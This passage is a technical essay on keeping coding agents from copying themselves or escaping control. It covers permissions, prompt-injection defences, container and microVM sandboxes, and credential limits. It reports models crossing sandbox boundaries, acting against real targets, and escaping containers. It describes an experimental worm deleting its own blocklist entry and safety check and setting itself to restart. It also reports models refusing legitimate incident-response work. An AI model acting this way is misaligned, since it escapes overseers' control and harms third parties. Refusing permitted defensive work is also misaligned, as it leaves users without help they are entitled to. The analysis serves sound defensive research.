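Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It already accepted that its target was real, and it assumed it had permission. It acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unmodified replays. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23 percent, and those cases were mostly harmless reading of pages. A firm note in the user's turn cut it to zero. An agent will make the same mistake with copies if it treats the ability to start an instance as permission to start it. Operators can reduce the risk by stating limits as instructions. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second is only a claim, which may be false.

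Some of the persistence came from the models being unable to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. A harness that lets an agent report failure may therefore prevent some violations that would otherwise look like a training defect.

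Anthropic estimates that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's. A control that reads a model's own account of events can repeat the model's mistakes. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When that reasoning was hidden, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

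Newer models do better, though unevenly. Anthropic built simulated tests using coding tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox, and hacking exercises whose only solution was out of scope.

| Claude model | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary (coding) | Took a severely harmful action (hacking exercise) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
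| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The coding column is more relevant to coding agents, and its fall to zero is the best evidence here that training can teach a model to respect a boundary. But Mythos 5.1, which never tried to cross the sandbox boundary, took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. Each time, it had correctly stated that the environment was a simulation, so the exercises do not show how it would behave in a real one.

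### Manipulated input and altered weights

A model can also misjudge its situation because someone has lied to it. According to Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, hackers got past Claude's guardrails by posing as a legitimate security firm and splitting their attack into innocent-looking tasks. A similar story could make an unauthorized copy look like routine scaling, and the model usually has no way to verify the story.

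Other agents can also influence an agent in this way, without any human attacker. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined transcripts from the OpenAI incident. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was out of scope and unethical, but they wanted to help their peers and thought the board's research into cheating would be useful. Some agents had the job of recruiting others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks, and they sometimes pressed the recruits hard. If agents sway each other this easily, refusals in a group of copies are not independent, and one agent's bad decision can spread to the rest.

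People can also permanently remove the safety guardrails of open-weight models by altering the weights, according to Puresource News. The open model Qwen3.5-122B refused in most of its runs in Air and colleagues' tests, but that offers no protection against someone who alters the model first. Training a hosted model to refuse also has no effect on an altered open model already running on someone else's machine.

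### Refusing legitimate work

Models can also refuse legitimate work, as Hugging Face found while investigating the July attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial providers' guardrails blocked requests to analyse logs full of real attack commands because the guardrails could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own hardware, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house.

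It is unclear from these accounts whether the models declined the requests or classifiers blocked them first. The difference affects the fix, because a developer can exempt a verified customer from a classifier more easily than it can retrain a model. Either way, the investigators didn't get the help they requested. Their purpose was defensive, so this also weakens the claim that refusals can be based on a request's purpose.

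Coding agents could fail in the same way over copying. A model that declined anything resembling replication would be useless for ordinary work such as scaling a service, starting subagents or setting up a new server. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to reduce caution as well as increase it, and Anthropic did so with Mythos 5. It trained one version with early forms of the environments that reward accepting a block, and another without them that also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version because staff found it much more usable, its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the normal variation between runs, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these environments averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better,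 compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now doubts that the environments caused much of the laziness and calls removing them a mistake.

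## Capability-based permissions

Permissions apply whether or not a model has learned to accept a block, but someone still has to choose what the agent may do. The form of the permissions affects what a copy inherits and whether a stranger's text can get the agent to use its access for a different purpose.

### Tickets and lists

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants its use. The history *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compare a capability to a ticket, because whoever presents it gets in. The main alternative is an access control list, which records who may use a resource, so the system must check the identity behind every request.

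In one design that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the hardware adds a bit to each word of memory to mark whether the word holds a capability. Only special instructions can switch the bit on, and every ordinary write switches it off, so a program can't forge a capability by writing the right numbers to memory. A harness could protect an agent's capabilities in a similar way by storing the real reference where the model can't access it and giving the model a label that means nothing outside the session.

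Access lists usually identify accounts. Miller, Yee and Shapiro wrote in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that they knew of no access-list system that treated individual running programs as separate holders of rights. When rights belong to the account, a developer's agent has ambient authority, meaning it can use the account's permissions without being given each one. Any copy it starts under the same account can do the same. In a capability system, a new program can use only the access it is given. An agent's copy therefore starts with no more access than the agent could pass on, although the agent may pass on everything it has.

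Saltzer and Schroeder saw this free passing of tickets as the main weakness of capabilities. A holder can give copies to others without the owner's knowledge, and the owner may have no way to cancel them except by destroying the resource. One remedy is a counter that limits how far a capability can travel from its source. An early MIT time-sharing system set the limit at two, much as coding harnesses now limit the nesting of subagents. To make capabilities cancellable, Miller and colleagues describe giving out a forwarder, which relays requests to the resource until the owner switches it off. Switching it off also ends access for anyone who received the forwarder second-hand. An operator could use this to disable an agent and all its copies at once, provided they all depended on the same forwarder.

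### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user typed the name of the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there.

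Hardy found no check on the file's name that would have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some had legitimate access to the compiler's own directory. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the block for each new one. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when the compiler received the extra permission. After that, the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two.

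In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it, and typing the file's name would not give the compiler access.

A coding agent can be misused in the same way as the compiler, but by many more people, because it works with a developer's authority while reading issue comments, web pages and messages from other agents. If someone posts a comment asking for another instance and the developer's account can start one, the agent can use that authority to start it. Capabilities alone help less here than they would have at Tymshare, because the compiler's code would have fixed which capability to use for each write. A model selects a capability each time, based on a prompt that mixes the developer's words with text from other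 sources, so a comment may lead it to use one that the developer supplied for another purpose. Researchers have therefore put further checks between the model and its tools.

### Three systems for checking calls

Three recent systems were designed mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts each task to the tool calls it needs. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it. A call that matches no rule fails with an error message, so the agent can try something else.

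A fixed policy would often be too narrow, because the tools a task requires may become clear only after it has started. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, for example, the tools it needs depend on the email's contents. Progent's language model can therefore propose a new policy after a tool returns its result. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refused. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot expand between approvals, even if an attacker has manipulated the model that writes the policies.

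On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions in banking, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. However, the software approved every expansion automatically, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions did not apply. Shi and colleagues reasonably chose this setting as a worst case, but it means that the protection came mostly from a language model correctly predicting what each task required. The first policy alone, without updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so this review may be practical.

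CaMeL instead restricts how each piece of data can be used. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how it divides the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a name or an address. CaMeL labels each value with its origin and limits on its use, and a policy function for each tool checks those labels before the tool runs. An email address taken from a stranger's message can therefore fail the check even though the plan includes sending an email. These labels are called capabilities, but unlike tickets in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, they do not give the holder access to anything.

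*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 percent on newly generated cases, though the agent completed few of its tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests that there were about 40 cases and that successful attacks fell from seven to one. CaMeL could not show any benefit on a set of older cases because the undefended model already resisted every attack in it.

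Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, found a gap in CaMeL. The calls followed the planned order, but attacker-controlled content still determined a value used in one of them. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default refuses any call whose arguments contain untrusted data, so the policy in this test was presumably more permissive. Many useful tasks need such a policy, because users often ask agents to act on something they have received.

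SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, deals with confused deputies among agents. In their example, an agent without access to a door lock asks a second agent, which has access, to operate it, and the second agent's call looks legitimate by itself. SEAgent labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. As the agents work, it keeps a graph of how information has passed among agents and tools. Before each tool call, it checks the paths in this graph against a set of rules and follows the first rule that matches, allowing the call, refusing it or asking the user. Under one rule, it refuses any moderately or highly sensitive write or execution that follows, directly or indirectly, from unvetted outside content.

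SEAgent reduced attack success to zero for injected instructions, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies, with little loss of task success. But coding agents often must read a public issue and then run a command, and SEAgent could block that sequence. Users can permanently allow a sequence that triggers a request for their approval, and on a coding project they would probably want many such exceptions.

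These attack rates all concern outsiders who plant instructions. Ji and colleagues explicitly assume that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them to, and Shi and colleagues assume a benign user. None of the studies tested an agent that starts copies on its own initiative, and the three designs would probably handle one differently. Progent would refuse the launch unless the policy allowed it. In CaMeL, the planning model could write the launch into its own plan, and the default check would not trigger if the launch used no untrusted data. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, and its rules against injection would not match a launch that no outside content had influenced. Operators who anticipated such launches could add a rule against them to CaMeL or SEAgent.

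### Permissions for one coding task

Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a project. A Progent-style policy for this task might contain five permissions:

| Tool | Calls the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Read a file | Any file in the project |
| Edit a file | Source code only, excluding tests, build-job definitions and agent instructions |
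| Run the tests | One fixed command, in a sandbox with no network access |
| Push a branch | One new branch in this repository |
| Open a pull request | One request, from that branch |

Every other call fails, including any attempt to merge the change, start a subagent, schedule a job or use a cloud account. The harness keeps the model-service key and the repository token outside the sandbox and uses them on the agent's behalf.

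With these permissions, the agent can still write a copy of its hundred-line harness into a source file and run it temporarily, because the tests execute the code it edits. But the copy would have no key for a hosted model, and no network connection to reach one or to download an open model. The code could persist after the session in the branch and the pull request, although any process the agent started should end with the sandbox.

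The pull request is the weak point because it may start a build job that runs the agent's code on a separate server before anyone has read it. If that server has network access and stored secrets, the code could use everything the sandbox withheld. The policy therefore protects against copying only if the build job is equally restricted or waits for a person to review the change.

### Where permissions fail

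The example also shows how harmless permissions combine. Editing source code and running tests are both routine, but an agent that can do both can run any program inside the sandbox. Checking each call separately does not reveal this, because the test command is the same every time. Ji and colleagues describe the equivalent problem on Android phones, where an app that can read a user's credentials passes them to another app that can reach the internet. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

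Someone also has to write the policy that sets an agent's permissions. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can compare that list with the app's code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent's task may come with only a plain-language request, without a developer or fixed code. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on a numbered issue to say that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change, but by then the agent's context contains text that strangers may have written. Starting again with an empty context would be safe but would discard the agent's work.

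Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that people make mistakes when they have to translate their protection needs into a very different specification language. Tallam and Miller expect the same problem at companies with hundreds of tools, where separate policy functions become inconsistent and repeat one another. Takashita had this problem when declaring what the AI parts of a trading application could do. The first draft barred them from changing settings, and four of the five entry points failed the check because the AI wrote its own log with the same function that changed settings. The rule had to distinguish between the files the function wrote to.

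Having a language model write the policies, as Progent does, saves this labour but makes the protection depend on a model's judgement again. Most of Progent's failures on ASB occurred because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that hostile text in a tool's results may lead Progent to loosen a policy. The solver would detect the loosening, but this helps only if the approver refuses it. I would still rather rely on a model to write a policy than to follow one, because a person can read the policy before the agent starts work.

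Some operators avoid the problem by listing only what an agent must not do. Saltzer and Schroeder consider this riskier than listing what is allowed, because a mistake in a list of prohibitions can let something through unnoticed, while a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and people soon complain. Takashita's trading application had a list of prohibitions, in the form of a test that searched one file for forbidden function names. One of those names appeared nowhere in the program, and the list omitted the functions that actually placed and sold orders. When Takashita planted eight violations in a copy of the program, the test caught two. A checker that traced which functions could reach which others caught all eight. On a second application, however, the checker at first found only three of the eleven routes to dangerous functions, because the new program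 made calls in ways it did not yet recognise.

Lists of prohibitions work less well when an agent can gain new tools. Takashita's coding agent could use 143 tools, but only 43 were visible at the start of the session. The agent could load the other 100 by searching for them, so a list based on the visible tools would have missed most of them.

A general shell undermines narrow permissions because a single tool can do the work of many. Takashita asked whether the agent could still achieve each of ten classes of effect after losing every tool for that class except the shell. It could for five: writing files, starting processes, reaching the network, changing the repository and reading secrets. Removing the shell alone would have eliminated only one class, since other tools covered the rest. A policy can set conditions on the text of a shell command, but a permitted command may run a script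 whose contents the policy never examines. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL also assumes tools with clear, specific meanings, which a general shell does not have.

The other five classes, including starting another agent and scheduling a future run, remained unavailable because the shell lacked the necessary credentials. This helps against harness copies that need a hosted model, but an agent whose shell can start processes and reach the network may still be able to install an open model if the machine is powerful enough. Whether an agent with a general shell can do this depends mostly on the sandbox around the shell.

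## Containers and virtual machines

Most sandboxes do not stop an agent with a general shell from starting a second instance of itself inside. They are meant to keep that instance away from the host's files and keys, and to end it when the operator deletes the sandbox. How well they do this depends largely on how much software the agent shares with the host, because a flaw in any shared part may let the agent out.

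### Four ways to separate a program from its host

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, files, processes and the network. Programs use these by sending the kernel requests called system calls. A sandbox either restricts these requests or sends them to a different kernel.

The simplest design leaves the agent's process on the host and attaches rules to it. The rules might let the process read the project folder but not the folder that holds the developer's keys. The process shares everything with the host except what the rules exclude, so it can reach anything their author overlooked. The host's kernel enforces the rules, so a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine.

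A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the process list and the network, so they can't see the host's files unless someone adds them. Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can expose the host and every other container on it. Containers also depend on a runtime, the software that creates them, and often on an orchestrator such as Kubernetes, which starts and stops them across a cluster. An agent that gains control of either may be able to start new containers with more access than its own.

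gVisor adds a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It handles the agent's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An agent that breaks the substitute kernel gets that program's restricted access, and would usually need a second flaw to take over the host.

A microVM runs its own kernel under a hypervisor, and the processor keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's. An agent that fully controls this kernel still controls only that microVM. To escape, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that emulates hardware devices, or the processor. Such a flaw could expose the host and every other virtual machine on it. MicroVM software such as Firecracker emulates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack.

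| Design | What the agent shares with the host | What one flaw can expose | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on one process (Sandlock) | The kernel, plus any files and network access the rules allow | The whole machine | 6 ms |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | The host and all its containers | 300 ms |
| Container with a substitute kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel, used indirectly | The substitute kernel's limited access | 200 ms |
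| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hypervisor, imitated devices and processor | In the guest kernel, one microVM; in the hypervisor, the host and all its virtual machines | 100 ms |

The approximate start-up times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026). By its figures, a microVM, the strongest boundary, starts faster than a Docker container. However, a microVM needs hardware support for virtualisation and a prepared system image, which a developer's laptop may lack. Large cloud providers typically use microVMs or substitute kernels, and OpenAI moved to microVMs after its July 2026 incident. Many open-source agents and local coding tools still rely on ordinary containers.

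### Rules on a developer's machine

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for agents that run on a developer's own computer, alongside the editor, source code and keys. Such an agent may issue dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 a minute, starting a new Docker container for each command would take nine seconds, while Sandlock would take about a fifth of a second. A harness can avoid most of that delay by keeping one container open for the session, but then every command runs with the same access.

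Sandlock has the kernel directly enforce rules whose verdict is known in advance, such as which folders a program may read. When the verdict depends on what the program does, such as which address it tries to reach, the kernel pauses the call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, to prevent the program from evading the check by changing the address afterwards. If the supervisor cannot decide safely, it refuses the call.

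The supervisor can change the rules during a task. Installing a project's packages requires the network, but running its tests usually does not, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name to confine it, because hostile code can rename or rewrite a tool. The supervisor can use the name to decide when to tighten the rules, but it and the kernel still have to enforce them.

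Sandlock has two features that bear directly on self-copying. It can cap the number of processes, but a limit high enough for an ordinary build probably leaves room for a hundred-line harness, and the cap doesn't count threads, which run in parallel inside one process. It can also hold back a program's file changes until someone has previewed them, then save or discard them all. Discarding them would remove any edit an agent had made to a start-up file to relaunch itself.

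In their threat model, Wang and Zheng assume that the sandboxed code may be hostile, but they trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the agent's harness, and exclude kernel flaws altogether. The sandbox gives reasonable protection against a careless agent or a package script that looks for keys. It is much weaker against an agent that can attack the kernel, since a single flaw there could defeat all the rules at once and expose everything the developer keeps on that machine.

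### How often agents escape containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measured how well agents exploit such flaws. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks. Four involve weaknesses in orchestration, eight in the runtime and its settings, and six in the kernel. Each task puts a container inside a virtual machine, and an agent succeeds if it retrieves text hidden in the virtual machine but outside the container. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers can test real escapes without endangering their own computers.

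The agent has a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container. The prompt tells it to escape but does not identify the weakness. In the original tests, each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

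Marchand and colleagues report success rates mainly by task difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5. The large models did well on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour, such as escaping containers misconfigured with excessive privileges or access to the runtime's own controls. The harder tasks included exploiting flaws in runtime and kernel code. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at level 3, and no model solved any task at levels 4 or 5. In early 2026, a correctly configured container would therefore have stopped most of the successful escapes.

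Within months, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Part of this gain may come from a token budget forty times larger, at 100 million, since Marchand and colleagues had already found that success rises with the number of tokens. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, so if it made all 90 attempts, it succeeded in about 84 percent of them, compared with roughly two-thirds for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

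In all 14 failures, the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues attribute such crashes to the agents' own exploits and reasonably count them as failures, since a crash would alert an operator and leave the agent unable to act. A crash is less reassuring where software automatically restarts the container and lets the agent try again. Many attempts in the original tests cost only about a dollar.

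Refusals may explain some of the differences between models' scores. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 because newer training had weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped early in 92 percent of its failures, and language resembling a refusal appeared in about 46 percent of its attempts. The Claude models almost never refused. A score on this benchmark therefore depends on both a model's ability to escape and whether it tries, and GPT-5.2's score of 27 percent probably understates what it could do if someone removed its refusals.

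The settings that make escape easy also occur outside benchmarks. Marchand and colleagues recount a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 found exposed container controls on the evaluation host and used them to start more containers and read protected files. The model was trying to solve its assigned exercise, not to copy itself, but starting new containers on the host is most of what it would have to do to copy its harness.

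Careful configuration and timely patching address the weaknesses in the benchmark, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against treating an ordinary container as a strong boundary on its own. It recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside to remove unneeded privileges. An agent that escapes the container is then still confined by the hypervisor, as it is in the benchmark.

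### Flaws that nobody has found yet

Every task in SandboxEscapeBench uses a documented kind of weakness with a known method of attack. Marchand and colleagues chose this limit to keep the test the same across models. They also excluded hypervisor escapes and hardware attacks. Mythos Preview's result therefore does not show that the model could escape a correctly configured, fully patched container, much less a microVM.

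Newer models do more than apply known attacks. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber ability partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both models beat the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, even though it had no deliberate way in, unlike earlier AISI networks.

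AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, called Zero Energy, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate Windows systems for corporate work, management and research. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login for those systems. Its only guidance was the objective, which was to take control of the research part of the network.

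| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

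*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alerts. Its software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services.

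AISI had turned off a Windows feature that uses a hypervisor to protect login secrets from the rest of the system, because it worked poorly inside the test's virtual machines. The models therefore did not face the Windows protection that most resembles a microVM. Their target was also the simulated company, not the hypervisor beneath it, so the result is only indirect evidence about sandbox escape.

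*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, is more cautious. It found in September that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Zero Energy was hardened but had the gaps that Zorz describes. Together, the findings suggest that operators should no longer treat the absence of known flaws as protection against the strongest models. An agent in an ordinary container can search for kernel flaws that would otherwise come to light over the coming months or years, whereas a microVM gives it much less code to search.

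### Keeping enforcement out of the agent's reach

A strong boundary is of little use if the agent can change the settings that enforce it. When Guan and colleagues contained their computer worm, their main design rule was that every control had to run at a higher level of privilege than the agent. The worm tried to gain administrator rights inside its virtual machines, and an agent with those rights can disable any firewall, monitor or off switch that runs there. The researchers therefore put the firewall, the web proxy and the launch checks on the host, outside the virtual machines.

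The worm showed why the rule was necessary. Its code contained a list of machines it must not attack. In several experiments, an agent found the list and removed the address of the machine it planned to target, but the controls on the host still blocked the attack. The code also included a check that stopped the worm from starting outside a virtual machine. When a fault in that check stopped some copies from starting, the parent agents removed the check and tried again. Guan and colleagues had intended the check only to prevent accidents, and the network boundary held throughout.

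The same rule applies to more ordinary controls on coding agents. An instruction in the prompt does not satisfy it, because only the model's own behaviour enforces the instruction. Neither does a cap on build runs if the agent can edit the file that sets it, or a harness's permission settings if the agent's shell can rewrite them. Sandlock is less clear-cut. Its supervisor runs outside the sandbox but on the same kernel as the agent, so it is out of the agent's reach only as long as that kernel is not compromised. Guan and colleagues rejected kernel-level access rules for their worm because they expected the worm to gain administrator rights over the kernel enforcing those rules.

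Controlling a virtual machine from its host also helps against persistence. In two runs, the worm set up its machine to restart a copy automatically if someone stopped it, although the researchers had not asked for this. The researchers removed these restart mechanisms when they found them. An operator who deletes the whole virtual machine from the host doesn't have to find them, provided no copy has left that virtual machine.

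Controls outside the agent's reach can still contain mistakes. After the experiments, Guan and colleagues found that a firewall rule on the host could have let a virtual machine send one-way traffic to a few host services under a false address. The virtual machine could not have opened an ordinary connection, and they recommend a stricter rule for future work. They also had to accept a larger boundary than a cloud provider would, because they needed Windows machines and direct access to GPUs. A coding agent that calls a hosted model rarely needs a GPU. Leaving the GPU out keeps the boundary smaller and makes it much harder to run a large open model inside it.

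### Smaller boundaries and proofs

Some engineers address unknown flaws by making the shared software small enough to prove correct. In formal verification, they write down precisely what a program must do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code meets this specification, which another program checks. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tried, the proof covers every input within its assumptions.

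The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that can also serve as a hypervisor. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its C code, fewer than 10,000 lines, matched its specification. The kernel is small because it leaves device drivers and file systems to separate programs. It controls access through capabilities in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 system prevents a program from changing another program's data without the authority to do so.

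The usual objection to formal verification was the effort required, since verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. AI has weakened that objection considerably. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude produced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to fix bugs in some of them before the properties held. Models that make unknown flaws easier to find may therefore also help defenders rule out whole classes of them.

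A proof about software can establish something much narrower than "this software is secure". For example, it might show only that a library cannot crash through a memory error while running in a single thread on inputs below a set size. It would not cover larger inputs, programs with several threads, or whether the library computes the right answer. A proof checker can confirm that a model's proof is valid, but a person still has to judge whether the proven property is useful.

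Proofs about code also rest on assumptions about the system it runs on. The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct, although later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The proof did not cover timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. A verified kernel may also run alongside an unverified network driver that has access to sensitive data.

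Misconfiguration is the more practical problem. In the easiest SandboxEscapeBench tasks, someone had given the container too much access and the software applied that setting as designed, so proving the runtime's code correct would not have prevented the escape. AISI's router mistake was also a configuration error. Verification is most promising for a microVM's boundary, where the central requirement is fairly simple to write down: the guest must not read or change memory outside its own. It is much harder to specify every safe combination of files, devices and privileges for a container on a general-purpose kernel.

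### Permitted services and valid credentials

Even a perfect microVM confines only what happens inside it. A useful coding agent has to send its changes to a repository and communicate with a model service, and some tasks require a cloud account. An agent that can rent a server with that account can start a copy there without attacking the hypervisor. Similarly, the pull request in the earlier example may cause a build server to run the agent's code outside the sandbox.

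Agents already tend to find these easier routes. During development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four unplanned ways to reach the hidden text, two of which used default login details for the virtual machine. The researchers disabled password logins and replaced the default keys. A stronger kernel boundary would not have removed these weaknesses. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, usually by basic means, including exposed credentials.

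If an operator moves an agent from a container to a microVM but leaves a cloud key with broad permissions inside, the agent can still request a new server from the cloud provider. The microVM passes the request on as ordinary network traffic, and the provider starts the server because the key is valid.

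## Credential scoping

To prevent copies on servers rented this way, an operator has to limit the cloud key's permissions or keep the key away from the agent. Most credentials that coding agents use work like Saltzer and Schroeder's tickets, in that the service accepts them from anyone who presents them. A copy that receives its parent's key therefore has the same access from any machine that can reach the service.

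### Five ways to narrow a credential

A credential lets its holder take certain actions on certain resources. Its issuer can limit it in five main ways.

| Limit | Example | Effect on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | One repository | It cannot touch other projects |
| Action | Read code and open pull requests | It cannot change build settings |
| Lifetime | One hour | It loses access when the token expires |
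| Audience | Valid only at the package registry | The token is useless at the cloud provider |
| Spending | $1,000 a month | Its total running time has a ceiling |

GitHub issues apps a token that combines the first three limits. The token expires after one hour. The program requesting it can restrict it to specific permissions and a list of up to 500 repositories, but both restrictions are optional. If the request omits them, the token covers all the app's repositories and permissions, so an agent working on one project could change every other project the app can write to.

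Expiry helps only if the agent can't renew the token. An agent with the app's signing key can get a new one at any time, so that key has to stay outside the sandbox. Some services also tie each token to a private key, which makes a stolen token useless without that key. This does little against an agent that can read both, because it can pass both to a copy.

### Handing over a token or making the call

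NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably through a credential broker, a separate program that supplies short-lived tokens on demand. agentgateway (2026), a project that develops a proxy for agents, objects that the agent still holds a reusable secret, even if the token is short-lived. The project favours a broker that makes the authenticated call itself.

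Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a broker of this second kind in the company's hosted agent service:

1. Claude asks to use an outside tool.
2. The request goes to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the session token to fetch the right credential from a vault outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy calls the outside service with that credential.

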